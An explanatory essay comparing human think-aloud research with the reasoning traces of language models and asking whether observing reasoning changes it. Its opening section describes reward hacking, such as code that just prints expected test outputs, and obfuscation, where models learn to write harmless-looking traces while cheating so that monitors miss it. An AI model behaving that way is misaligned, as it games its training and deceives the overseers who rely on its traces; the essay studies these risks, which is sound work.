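# Does observing reasoning change it? Think-aloud studies and trained language models

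## What it means to observe reasoning

In think-aloud studies, people say their thoughts as they come while doing a task, without explaining or describing them. Psychologists record the speech and use it as evidence of how someone reached an answer, which the answer alone rarely shows. AI developers now have a similar record, because many language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning to find out whether a model is cheating or deceiving anyone. Either record is much less useful if making or using it changes the reasoning. Psychologists have argued for decades about when that happens in people. The question is newer for language models and takes a somewhat different form.

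### A session of thinking aloud

*The Think Aloud Method* (van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg, 1994) explains how to run a think-aloud session. The participant sits comfortably in a quiet room. The experimenter reads out a short instruction, such as "Please keep talking out loud while solving the problem", and avoids "Tell me what you think", which people may hear as a request for their opinions. The participant then practises on a puzzle, and the experimenter corrects participants who start analysing their own methods. During the real task, the experimenter says only "Keep on talking", and only when the participant falls silent. Afterwards, someone transcribes the recording, including stammers and pauses, which can take ten times as long as the session.

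In one example of such transcripts, two psychology students worked on the same problem. They had to find a son's age, given that his age and his parents' ages add up to 80, the parents are the same age, and the father is twice as old as the son. One student called the three ages F, M and S, wrote down three equations, reduced them to "5 times S is 80" and got 16. The other started by guessing that both parents were 30, which made the son 20, and rejected that because a 30-year-old cannot have a son of 20. A later guess implied that the mother had given birth at nine. After several more tries and an "I don't understand it anymore", this student arrived at 32, 32 and 16.

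Both solvers would get full marks on a written test, but their transcripts show that one used algebra and the other used trial and error, rejecting bad guesses based on common knowledge about families.

### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each new token depends on the text so far. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write reasoning before an answer. The text before the answer is its reasoning trace, or trace for short. Many researchers call it the chain of thought.

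The Chinese company DeepSeek described a version of this training that uses reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make high-reward attempts more likely. DeepSeek instructed the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and fixed rules rewarded correct final answers and proper use of the markers.

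What matters for training is how an attempt compares with the other 15. For attempt *i* with reward *r*, the comparison is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose four attempts are right and earn 1, twelve are wrong and earn 0, and all 16 use the markers properly, so that the formatting reward cancels out. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far a single update can go. That text includes the trace, so styles of reasoning that tended to come before right answers become more common, even though nobody graded the reasoning.

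DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps with 32 questions in each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew much longer, and it began to check its work and start again, which DeepSeek had not taught it to do. In one trace, it stops partway through some algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait." and rechecks its working.

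A scoring rule only approximates what the developers want, so a model can earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. This is called reward hacking. For example, if the rule runs a program against a known set of test cases, a model could submit code that just prints the expected outputs. DeepSeek used fixed rules for mathematics and code partly because it had seen reward hacking when the grader was a neural network.

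### Reactivity and veridicality

A verbal report can fail in two separate ways. The procedure used to observe a process can change that process, which is called reactivity. The report can also lack veridicality, meaning that it doesn't accurately match the thinking it reports. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, divide failures of veridicality into omissions, where people leave out thoughts they had, and commissions, where they report thoughts they never had.

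A spoken report can omit much of a person's reasoning even if speaking doesn't change that reasoning. In an example from Ericsson and Simon's *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998), someone who multiplies 24 by 36 aloud says things like "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four" and "seven twenty". A listener can fill in the rest: six fours are 24, so carry the 2; six twos plus 2 make 14; that gives 144 for the 6 in 36, and 720 for the 30. Most of this goes unspoken, but on Ericsson and Simon's theory, such muttering leaves the sequence of thoughts as it would have been in silence.

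If the same person is asked to explain the calculation to somebody else, they have to expand their shorthand into sentences that another person can follow. Ericsson and Simon argue that this pushes people towards more orderly methods, because those are easier to explain. The person may describe the orderly method accurately, but they would have done the calculation differently without the request.

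Researchers usually test for reactivity with a silent control, a group that does the same task without speaking. Russo and colleagues made this comparison on four tasks and found that reactivity can help or hurt performance. Thinking aloud raised accuracy at choosing the better of two gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered accuracy at mental addition by 14.

Veridicality is harder to test because it requires independent evidence of what the person was thinking. Occasionally an experimenter can create this evidence. Van Someren and colleagues describe a 1931 study by the psychologist Norman Maier in which people had to tie together two ropes that hung too far apart to reach at once. The experimenter brushed against one rope, as if by accident, and set it swinging. People given this hint and a pair of scissors found the solution (tie an object to one rope and swing it) much faster than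 people without help. Yet those who reported that the answer came to them all at once said that they had not noticed the swinging rope, or had not used it. Their reports left out the hint's influence, and they could hardly have corrected this, because they seem not to have known what had helped them.

### Four acts that "observation" covers

Observing reasoning can mean getting the reasoner to put thoughts into words, reading those words, letting the reasoner know that someone reads them, or rewarding and penalising them. A think-aloud session combines several of these. The participant talks because the experimenter asked, knows the session is being recorded, and is corrected during practice, which mildly penalises the wrong kind of talk. With a model, a developer can do each of these things without the others, so they are worth asking about separately.

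Putting reasoning into words can itself change the reasoning. Models often answer better when asked to reason in writing, but there are exceptions, and some also apply to people. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites artificial grammars, face recognition and learning a concept from examples as tasks where reasoning in words makes both do worse.

Reading a finished trace cannot change it. The reader may be a person, but is more often a second model. Either one is a monitor if it reads another model's trace or actions to flag misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that in almost every setting tested, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. One reason is that when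 a model misbehaves, its trace often describes the misbehaviour openly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives "Let's hack" as an example.

Reading a trace does not change it, but what developers do afterward may affect the traces that later models write. Suppose a developer learns from a trace that the model has been exploiting a bug in a training exercise, and sensibly fixes the bug and trains again. Such repairs remove only the exploits that a model wrote about. Those it used without mentioning them stay in the exercises and continue to earn reward. Korbak and colleagues warn that these repairs might put "evolutionary pressure" on traces over several training runs, even if no run ever scores a trace.

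Knowing that their reasoning will be read can affect people even without a reward. Participants who expect their mistakes to become public may switch to slower and more careful strategies. Russo and colleagues call this a motivational shift and cautiously suggest that it partly explains why thinking aloud helped with the gambles. They also found changes in accuracy on some tasks when people solved the problems in silence and reported their thoughts only afterwards, so talking could not have caused those changes, though expecting to talk might have. A model can learn from its instructions or training that it has a reader, and Korbak and colleagues listed it as an open question whether that would make its traces less informative.

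Rewards and penalties create optimization pressure, meaning that training reinforces whatever raises reward. The pressure is direct when the trace is scored and indirect when only the answer is. DeepSeek applied both kinds to the successor to the model described above. The earlier model had mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so the company added a reward for the share of words in the right language, accepting slightly worse performance in exchange for readable text. Its harmlessness reward also covered the whole response, including the reasoning. Its helpfulness reward scored only the final summary, which *DeepSeek-R1* explains as a way to interfere less with the reasoning.

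Direct pressure on what a trace contains can teach a model to hide misbehavior. If training penalizes traces that mention cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. The second habit is called obfuscation, a learned tendency to write harmless-looking traces while misbehaving. OpenAI argues in human terms for leaving traces alone, describing them as a private space where a model can think without punishment. Korbak and colleagues say that scoring the reasoning could also teach a model to reason more safely, and they consider it unsettled how much pressure of either kind a trace can take.

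Indirect pressure on the reasoning trace is harder to avoid, because the same weights produce the trace and the answer. Training a model to give answers that look good can also train it to write traces that look good.

### Where people and models differ

The silent control works because a person can usually do the task either aloud or in silence. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people think aloud while they tried to make 24 from four given numbers using arithmetic. Another 60 played in silence. On the same problems, the talkers solved 49% and the silent group 53%, a gap that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). The talkers took 125.1 seconds on average, against 117.7 for the silent group. Talking slowed people down and may have slightly reduced the number of correct answers, but the same problems were hard for both groups,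 and there was no sign that talking turned the game into a different task.

A model may be unable to carry out the same process silently. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information upwards through a fixed stack of layers each time they produce a token. Results from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only through the token that the model writes and then reads. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning steps has to pass through the trace, which serves as the model's working memory. Removing the trace therefore takes away memory that the model needs for long reasoning, whereas a person who stops talking can still think silently.

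Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, up to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks, and none of the models could write any reasoning before answering. This measures how much a model can work out without producing a trace for a monitor to read. It doesn't show whether writing the trace distorts some original, unwritten reasoning, because on hard problems there may be no such original. Easier problems are closer to the human case, because a model may have only a propensity to reason in writing, as Korbak and colleagues put it, and no need to.

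Speech can also be part of how people work through a problem. Some do sums better, for example, when they can hear their intermediate results. But a person still has working memory after they stop talking, while a transformer that stops writing loses most of its substitute for it.

People and models also change on different timescales. A person adapts within the session, by getting better at the task or by trying harder because somebody is listening. Wurgaft and colleagues gave each participant ten problems and paid 10 cents for each one solved, and the typical participant finished in 34 minutes. A model can also respond to what it reads in a single conversation, but its weights normally stay fixed while it works. Training changes the weights, over episodes that can number in the millions, and the changes carry over into every later conversation. These changes don't depend on the model knowing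 that anyone is watching. If traces that leave something out receive slightly more reward than traces that include it, training will favour the omission, even if no trace mentions a reader.

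## When thinking aloud leaves performance unchanged

The standard account of when people can talk without changing how they think comes from Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), which they expanded into a book (1984, revised 1993). At the time, many psychologists dismissed all spoken reports as introspection, the old practice in which trained observers described the workings of their own minds. They accepted such reports as a source of ideas but not as evidence. Ericsson and Simon thought this was a waste. They argued that psychologists who record speech should have a theory of how people produce it, just as a physicist who weighs something relies on a theory of how the balance works.

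### From attention to speech

Ericsson and Simon treat thinking as a sequence of states. In each state, a person is attending to a handful of items (perhaps four) in short-term memory, such as a number, an image and the next thing to do. New items push out old ones. People can report an item directly while it is in short-term memory. After that, they have to retrieve it from long-term memory, if it was stored there, or guess what they must have been thinking.

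People thinking aloud can report only what passes through short-term memory, which limits how much detail their speech can reveal. Someone who adds 3 and 4 gets 7 straight from memory, with no steps in between to report. Once practice makes a skill automatic, its intermediate results no longer pass through short-term memory, so the person works faster and has less to say.

The theory sorts spoken reports into three levels, according to what has to happen between having a thought and saying it.

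- Level 1: The thought is already in words or numbers, and the person only has to voice it.
- Level 2: The person is attending to something that isn't in words, such as an image, and has to find words for it.
- Level 3: The request calls for something extra. The person has to pick out thoughts of a particular kind, or come up with information they wouldn't otherwise have attended to, such as their reasons.

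Thinking aloud covers Levels 1 and 2, and directed verbalization is Level 3. Even a harmless-sounding request can be Level 3. In some driving experiments, people had to report every traffic hazard they saw, so they had to judge whether each thing they noticed was a hazard.

The predictions rest on the assumption that what people attend to now determines what they think next. At Level 1, speaking adds nothing to what they attend to, so every thought up to the answer should be the same as it would have been in silence. Accuracy should not change, and the 1980 paper predicted no change in speed either. At Level 2, finding words takes time and some mental capacity. People should work more slowly and leave some thoughts unsaid, but still reach the same answer through much the same steps. At Level 3, new thoughts join the sequence and can change the ones that follow, so accuracy may rise or fall.

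This argument has a gap, because speaking could add nothing to the sequence and still use up capacity the task needs. Ericsson and Simon allowed for this in their 1984 book, in a passage that Russo and colleagues quote. People keep partial results in mind by silently repeating them. If they stop repeating one number to talk about another, they may forget the first. Talking can therefore disrupt tasks that put a heavy load on short-term memory.

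### One multiplication at three levels

The muttered multiplication described earlier is Level 1 because the numbers are already in verbal form. *Theoretical Implications from Protocol Analysis on Testing and Measurement* (Ericsson, 1987) includes a transcript of someone multiplying 36 by 24 this way, starting with the 4. The speaker says "144 plus 72" when the sum is 144 plus 720, presumably because they were lining up columns and didn't need the zero.

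Suppose someone else does the multiplication by picturing it on a sheet of paper. They see 144 with 720 underneath and have to turn the picture into words, such as "one forty-four on top, seven twenty below", which makes this Level 2. It takes a moment longer, but the picture and the next step are the same as they would have been in silence. A more natural example is Ericsson's question about how many windows there are in your parents' house. One woman who answered it aloud counted room by room, from "3 windows in the living room" to one in the attic, and got 28. She was probably walking through the house in her mind and counting what she saw.

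For Level 3, suppose the experimenter asks for a reason for every step. Most people start with the 4 because they learned to do so at school, and they rarely think about why. Having to justify it may lead them to consider other methods. They might notice that 36 is 30 + 6 and 24 is 30 − 6, which makes the product 30² − 6², or 900 − 36. The answer is still 864, but they reached it by a different route, with fewer partial results to remember. Even the instruction "tell me whenever you carry a digit" would be Level 3, because the person would have to watch for carrying as well as do it.

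### How to run the session

The experimenter has to keep people at Levels 1 and 2, which is hard because people are used to explaining themselves. Many students have had to solve problems at a blackboard in front of a class, and Ericsson notes that some of them treat a think-aloud session the same way. The instructions are meant to prevent this. In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) used a script, developed with Ericsson's advice, that asks participants to say everything they think from the moment they see a question until they answer it. It tells them to talk constantly, without planning or explaining what they say, and to "act as if you are alone in the room speaking to yourself".

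The warm-up tasks should be easy to talk through. Ericsson and Simon suggest multiplying 24 by 36. In *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013) had people multiply 11 by 12, count the windows in a friend's home, name 20 animals, and take a pen apart and put it back together. This gave them practice at voicing thoughts that start out as numbers, images and movements.

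During the real task, the experimenter says nothing beyond the reminders to keep talking. A question like "Why did you do that?" would start a conversation, and the participant would begin talking for a listener. People who test websites and software often ask users about their feelings and reasons anyway, because they value the extra information more than undisturbed behaviour. Hertzum and Holmegaard cite several studies in which this relaxed form of thinking aloud changed what users did.

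Even neutral reminders push people to speak when the task may need all their attention. Russo and colleagues prefer slow participants to incomplete reports, and incomplete reports to altered thinking. They therefore recommend plenty of practice beforehand and few reminders during the task.

An experimenter could keep talking from interfering with the task by letting people work in silence and asking them afterwards what they had been thinking. Ericsson expected such reports to be fairly complete for tasks that take about 5 to 30 seconds, but Russo and colleagues found that people reported less afterwards than while working. On some pattern puzzles, people who talked while solving made 17.7 statements per problem, while those who tried to recall their thoughts afterwards, with only their own answer in front of them, made 4.6. Even on sums that took about 15 seconds, people made a quarter fewer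 statements afterwards.

### Comparisons with silence

Ericsson and Simon had few clean comparisons to draw on in 1980. One of the best was a 1973 study by Karpf, in which people saw pairs of letters that differed in features such as size, colour and border, and had to work out which feature mattered. Forty people thought aloud and 20 worked in silence. There was no reliable difference in the number of problems they solved, but those who thought aloud took about 50% longer. The theory predicts this for Level 2, because the letters were pictures that people could easily describe in words.

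Another comparison looked at the steps people took as well as their success. Allen Newell and Simon had asked seven people to prove theorems in logic while thinking aloud, and other researchers had records of 64 people at Yale who worked on the same two problems in silence. Both groups tried much the same steps about equally often, including the same dead ends. This is stronger evidence than equal scores, because people can get the same score in different ways. However, only seven people thought aloud, and the two sets of sessions also differed in other ways.

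Ericsson also describes a 1985 analysis in which he and Gerhard Deffner examined where the extra time goes. People who think aloud speak in bursts of 100 to 150 words a minute and are silent for most of the session. Once Deffner and Ericsson subtracted the time spent speaking, the talkers took no longer than the silent group. People seem to slow or pause their work briefly while they speak and then carry on as before. By 1987, Ericsson was presenting the extra time as a consequence of the theory, although the 1980 version had predicted no slowing when thoughts were already in words.

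The largest test is a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011). They collected 94 studies that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. By Hertzum and Holmegaard's count, 47 of these used thinking aloud in the strict sense, with 1,995 participants. On average, thinking aloud made people slower but did not otherwise affect their performance.

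In another 27 studies, with 875 participants, people asked to explain what they were doing did better than silent controls. Hertzum and Holmegaard write that explaining accounted for 24% of the variation in performance, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.49. That would be a surprisingly large effect for such a mixed set of experiments. If 0.24 was instead the correlation, explaining accounted for only about 6% of the variation.

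Ericsson and Simon had predicted the contrast between thinking aloud and explaining. Ericsson had a stake in the result, but many other researchers ran the underlying experiments.

### Four tasks and two exceptions

Russo and colleagues had already found tasks on which thinking aloud changed accuracy. Their 24 students practised for one session, then did a different task in each of four more. They added three three-digit numbers in their heads, working from right to left without going back to an earlier column, and solved anagrams, such as turning GORRI into "rigor". They also chose the better of two gambles and solved Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out which figure completes a pattern. On each task, six students thought aloud, six worked in silence, and 12 reported their thoughts after each problem.

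| Task | Expected effect of talking | Change in accuracy | Average time, silent and aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Possible harm, because of the heavy memory load | Down 14 points | 14.8 and 15.9 seconds |
| Anagrams | None, except perhaps slower work | No reliable change | 14.2 and 20.4 seconds |
| Gambles | None, except perhaps slower work | Up 20 points | 33.8 and 41.2 seconds |
| Raven's matrices | Possible change, because people must put pictures into words | No reliable change | 35.8 and 38.4 seconds |

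The times are for correct answers, and only the slowdowns on anagrams and gambles were statistically reliable.

The addition result fits the theory fairly easily, given the exception for tasks that fill short-term memory. The result for gambles is harder to explain. To choose between a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30, you have to work out that the first is worth about $2.21 on average and the second about $2.32. That is mental multiplication, which Ericsson and Simon use as a warm-up because it is so easy to do aloud, so under their theory talking should not have changed accuracy. Besides the motivational shift described earlier, Russo and colleagues suggest that hearing their own partial results may have helped the talkers, though this too is speculative.

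The study is better evidence that thinking aloud can affect accuracy than of how large the effects are. Each student solved 45 test problems per task, which measures individual accuracy fairly well, but different students did the gambles aloud and silently, six in each group. If the talking group happened to include a couple of students who were unusually good at multiplication, they could account for a good part of the 20 points.

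Ericsson and Simon still wrote in 1998 that studies with proper instructions had found no changes in the sequence of people's thoughts. Russo and colleagues measured accuracy, not the sequence of thoughts, but it is hard to see how people could get 20 points better at choosing gambles without doing something differently.

The theory may also explain too much. Ericsson and Simon proposed in 1980 that if talking changes performance on a task, researchers can use the change as a clue to how people do the task. That is reasonable when independent evidence supports the new description of how they do it. Without such evidence, anyone could explain away an awkward result by deciding afterwards that the task had required Level 3.

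### Eleven IQ points for older adults

Thinking aloud can improve scores on Raven's matrices, at least for some people. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019), a review of how people respond to being asked about their own thinking, describes a 2010 experiment by Fox and Neil Charness. Older adults who thought aloud, without being asked to explain anything, scored the equivalent of 11 IQ points higher than those who worked silently. Younger adults showed no such gain, consistent with Russo and colleagues' finding that talking made no reliable difference to students' accuracy on the same test.

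Talking had no effect on three other tasks in the experiment: learning pairs of words, comparing drawings of cubes and mental multiplication. Fox and Charness suspected that talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but they found no support for this when they tested it, so the gain remains unexplained. The gain is a bigger problem for the theory than a slowdown would have been, because putting a pattern into words is Level 2, which should take extra time and leave accuracy about the same.

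Level 2 thinking aloud can apparently also lower performance. Hertzum and Holmegaard cite a 2010 study in which Kenneth Gilhooly and colleagues gave people verbal and spatial problems. Thinking aloud made no difference on the verbal problems, but it reduced the number of spatial problems people solved. One possible reason is that describing something in words can interfere with thinking about it in other ways, an idea also found in research on insight problems and memory for faces.

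### Two newer experiments

Byrd and colleagues tested whether thinking aloud changes how people answer ten trick questions. In one, you pass the person in second place in a race and have to say what place you are in now. The tempting answer is first, but the right answer is second. They recruited 99 people on a university campus and randomly assigned them to think aloud or work as usual. They found no effect of thinking aloud on the number of right answers or tempting wrong ones.

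The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. With 47 people in the think-aloud group and 52 in the silent group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Byrd and colleagues describe their samples as minimal. After each answer, they also asked everyone whether the tempting answer had occurred to them. That question may have made the silent group more suspicious of the next problem, which would have hidden any benefit of thinking aloud.

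Wurgaft and colleagues had far more participants think aloud in their arithmetic game. The small drop in accuracy described earlier is still compatible with no loss, or with a loss about twice as large. The small size of the silent group limited the precision of the comparison, so having even more participants think aloud would hardly have helped.

Wurgaft and colleagues also dropped 1,240 of the talkers' 6,400 attempts because the recordings contained no speech or nothing relevant to the game. They could not screen the silent group in this way. If people tended to go quiet when they were stuck, removing those attempts would make the talkers look better than they were. The extra time that talkers took is also hard to separate from their accuracy. An attempt ended only with a correct solution or after three minutes, so each additional failure raised the average time.

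Wurgaft and colleagues' best evidence that talking left the reasoning alone is that talkers and silent players found similar problems hard. They repeatedly split the talkers into random groups of 30 and compared how often each group solved each problem. The correlation between two groups of talkers was 0.83. The correlation between talkers and silent players was 0.79, which was not significantly lower. If talking had led people to use a very different method, some problems should have become easier and others harder. The test would not detect a change of method that affected all the problems equally.

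### What an average near zero can hide

Averages can conceal opposite effects. When Russo and colleagues combined their four tasks, accuracy did not differ significantly between talking and silence, because the gain on gambles offset the loss on addition. Double and Birney raise the possibility that the average in the 2011 meta-analysis contains a similar mixture. They have Fox and Charness's result in mind, since a gain that appears only in older adults on one kind of test will barely move an average across dozens of studies.

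People can also get equal scores while reaching their answers in different ways. In Byrd and colleagues' recordings, about 80% of right answers showed signs of reflection, such as someone saying "first" and then correcting themselves. In the rest, people just gave the right answer. If thinking aloud made people reflect more often without changing how many questions they got right, researchers couldn't detect it by comparing scores. They can't check this directly, because people who work in silence leave no recording to compare.

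Some tasks avoid this problem by leaving a record of moves. Ericsson compared people who solved sliding-tile puzzles aloud with people who solved them silently. Both groups reached the same intermediate goals, but the talkers made more moves on the first several puzzles. The silent group may have planned further ahead. However, they also typed their moves into a computer, while the talkers told an experimenter which tiles to move, so thinking aloud may not have caused the difference.

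Many of the older experiments were too small for a null result to be good evidence that thinking aloud has no effect. Russo and colleagues reviewed 14 studies that had used suitable tasks and instructions. Of the seven more rigorous ones, three found that talking slowed people down, and a fourth found that people solved fewer problems in a fixed time. None of the other seven found any effect, but they generally had fewer participants, and some measured only accuracy or only speed. Russo and colleagues also worried that researchers who find that thinking aloud disrupts their task may abandon the method without publishing. A meta-analysis can make up for small samples by pooling them, but it would still miss these unpublished results.

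Hertzum and Holmegaard report that, in a simulation of fighting a forest fire, people who gave reasons for their actions did worse than people who worked silently. People who only thought aloud came somewhere in between and did not differ significantly from either group. Citing this null result as evidence that thinking aloud is harmless would be misleading, because it is equally consistent with thinking aloud being as harmful as giving reasons.

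A null result applies only to the conditions tested. In 12 of the 47 think-aloud studies in the meta-analysis, people worked under time limits, and thinking aloud harmed their performance no more than in the other 35. Fox, Ericsson and Best took this to mean that the limits had been generous enough. But in all 47 studies, people did one task at a time, whereas doctors and office workers are often interrupted.

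Hertzum and Holmegaard had 32 people crack four-digit codes, half of them while thinking aloud. On some codes, participants had only 25 seconds for each guess. On most, a sound, a flash on the screen or both interrupted them every 15 to 25 seconds, and they had to match a shape or colour before returning to the code. Time pressure did not change the effect of thinking aloud, but the type of interruption changed how thinking aloud affected the number of codes people cracked and the time they took. Those who thought aloud were also slower to deal with the interruptions.

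These results need repeating because each group had only 16 people. But they support Russo and colleagues' advice to include a silent control group whenever researchers use thinking aloud on a new kind of task, instead of relying on the theory or on the average from other tasks. Russo and colleagues hoped these checks would eventually produce a list of tasks on which people can safely think aloud, so that later researchers could skip the silent group.

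## What happens when people must give reasons or expect to be judged

In a proper think-aloud session, the experimenter wants people to keep talking but doesn't mind what they say. Many researchers also ask people why they made a choice, which method they used or how sure they are. People often don't have the answer in mind, and working it out adds steps that aren't part of the silent task. In the meta-analysis described earlier, explaining helped on average, but it can also make people do worse if the extra steps mislead them.

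### A reason for every move

Much of the evidence comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs on one of them, the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 63 for six.

Robert Gagné and Ernest Smith (1962) had 28 boys practise on small versions of the puzzle, working up to five discs, and then solve it with six. During practice, half of the boys had to give a reason for each move. Nobody had to speak during the final puzzle, but the boys who had practised giving reasons made fewer than 10 unnecessary moves on average, compared with roughly 50 to 60 for the others. Gagné and Smith also told half of each group to look for a general principle, which made no reliable difference.

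Giving reasons helps so much because it makes you look ahead. If you have to justify putting the smallest disc on the middle peg, you can't say much about that move by itself, so you have to consider what comes later. The largest disc can't move until the other five are stacked on the spare peg. Building that stack becomes a subgoal, which splits the 63 moves into 31 to build it, one to move the largest disc, and 31 to put the others back on top.

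Hallgren (1976), in *Effects of Verbalization, Tempo, and Problem Size on Problem Solving*, sets out how much a subgoal can save. If a puzzle takes *n* moves and there are *m* options at each, trial and error may have to cover *mⁿ* sequences. A subgoal halfway replaces this with two shorter searches:

$$m^n \;\rightarrow\; 2\,m^{n/2}$$

If a problem takes 20 moves with two options at each, finding a subgoal halfway cuts the number of sequences to search from 1,048,576 to 2,048. Many people apparently don't look for subgoals until someone asks them for a reason, though anyone could do so in silence.

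Saying the reasons aloud seems to matter very little. In a 1971 follow-up by Larry Wilder and Donald Harvey, one group was told to state its reasons aloud, another was told only to think of them, and a third got neither instruction. The first two groups did about equally well, and both made fewer moves than the third.

Giving reasons also slows people down, so they might do better just because they stop to think. Hallgren tested this with 84 students, who solved the puzzle with five or six discs while working silently, thinking aloud or giving reasons. Half of them had to wait at least seven seconds between moves. The delay helped people on the larger puzzle, but those who gave reasons still made the fewest unnecessary moves when everyone had to wait. On six discs, 42% of the silent group moved the three largest discs into arrangements that the ideal solution avoids, while none of those who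 gave reasons did.

Among those who thought aloud, it was 92%. They also repeated themselves more, making an average of seven moves in sequences they had already been through at least twice, compared with two in the silent group. This is evidence against Ericsson and Simon's theory, which says that thinking aloud should leave the route to a solution unchanged. However, only 14 students thought aloud on the six-disc puzzle, and Hallgren had asked them for a "steady stream of talking", which may have led them to talk when they needed silence to plan. The silent group also spoke, since everyone had to announce each move.

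A more recent experiment gives much less reason to expect a benefit. Blech (2025), in *Can Self-Explanations and Thinking Aloud Promote Performance at the Tower of Hanoi*, had 89 people solve eight four-disc problems. Those who had to explain where they were moving each disc and why took the longest, and overall needed about as many moves as everyone else. Blech concludes that explaining helped people who already knew the puzzle and didn't help novices. The effect of the instructions differed between these two groups (p = 0.024), but it was not significant within either one (p = 0.105 for the experienced, 0.207 for the novices). People rated their familiarity with the puzzle after solving the problems, so some may have called themselves experienced because they had done well.

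Blech suggests that explaining overloads novices, who already have too much to keep in mind. This is plausible, though nobody recorded what the participants said. The size of the puzzle may matter too. Blech's problems took at most 15 moves, and in Hallgren's experiment giving reasons helped more with six discs than with five, presumably because there was more to gain from planning.

### Explaining a text to yourself

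If explaining changes how pupils think, teachers might be able to use it to help them learn. In a small 1989 study of students learning physics from worked examples, the four who later solved the most problems had given 15.3 explanations per example, compared with 2.8 for the other four. This doesn't show that explaining helped them, since stronger students may simply explain more.

In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) therefore asked fourteen 13- and 14-year-olds to explain to themselves each sentence of a 101-sentence text about blood circulation. Ten others read the text twice instead. One sentence said that the right side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs and the left side pumps it to the rest of the body. One pupil added that the wall between the two sides is there "so that the blood doesn't get mixed up". The text hadn't said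 that, and the pupil might never have thought of it without being asked to explain the sentence.

Test scores rose by 32 percentage points among the pupils who explained and by 22 among those who didn't. On the hardest questions, which required inferences beyond the text, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. Chi and colleagues had the second group read the text twice to make study times roughly equal, but the explainers still spent an average of two hours and five minutes on it, compared with one hour and six minutes for the others. The experimenter also stopped the explainers at 22 points in the text to ask what particular parts of the circulatory system were for, and pressed them when they were vague. Some of the explainers' larger gain may come from the extra time and from the hints these questions gave about what mattered.

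Prompting also helped in most later experiments. Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 69 comparisons and found an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists their results by what the prompt asked for.

| What learners had to do | Benefit in standard deviations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualise the material | 0.87 | 13 |
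| Explain it | 0.68 | 12 |
| Justify a step or answer | 0.42 | 20 |
| Justify it for another person | 0.43 | 8 |
| Reflect on their own thinking | 0.19 (not significant) | 3 |

Justifying something to another person helped about as much as justifying it to oneself. Finding a justification may therefore matter more than having an audience, but the figures come from different experiments with different materials, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

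*Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found that prompting students to explain the material to themselves led to small to moderate gains on tests given straight after the lesson. It found much less evidence that the prompts help in ordinary classrooms or that the gains last.

### Choosing jam by its reasons

Looking for reasons helps people solve a puzzle because the good reasons are facts about the puzzle, but people's reasons for liking something may be much less reliable. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Some students just rated the jams, while others first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one.

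The ratings of students who gave no reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who gave reasons.

Wilson and Schooler think people asked for reasons list whatever is plausible and easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then adjust their preferences to fit the list. Hertzum and Holmegaard describe this as looking for the option with the best reasons instead of the best option. The students also had little reason to try to impress anyone, because the experimenter presented the list as a way to organise their thoughts and didn't keep it.

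Agreement with experts is an odd standard for personal taste, since arguably nobody can be wrong about which jam they like. But students who gave no reasons agreed with the experts quite well, so untrained people could detect something in the jams, and writing down reasons made students respond to it less.

### Questions that suggest an answer

When people are asked how they are thinking, they may infer how they are supposed to think. Suppose a researcher asks, "Did you use a subgoal?" A "yes" is weak evidence that they did, because people can say it without remembering anything. They may also infer that subgoals are useful and start using them on the next problem, if only to have something to report.

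Elizabeth Kirk and Mark Ashcraft demonstrated this with simple arithmetic in *Telling Stories* (2001). Psychologists disagree about how often adults remember that 6 + 7 is 13 and how often they work it out, for example as 6 + 6 + 1. Many researchers had asked people after each sum how they had got the answer. Kirk and Ashcraft varied the instructions, suggesting to some people that adults normally remember the answers and to others that adults normally work them out.

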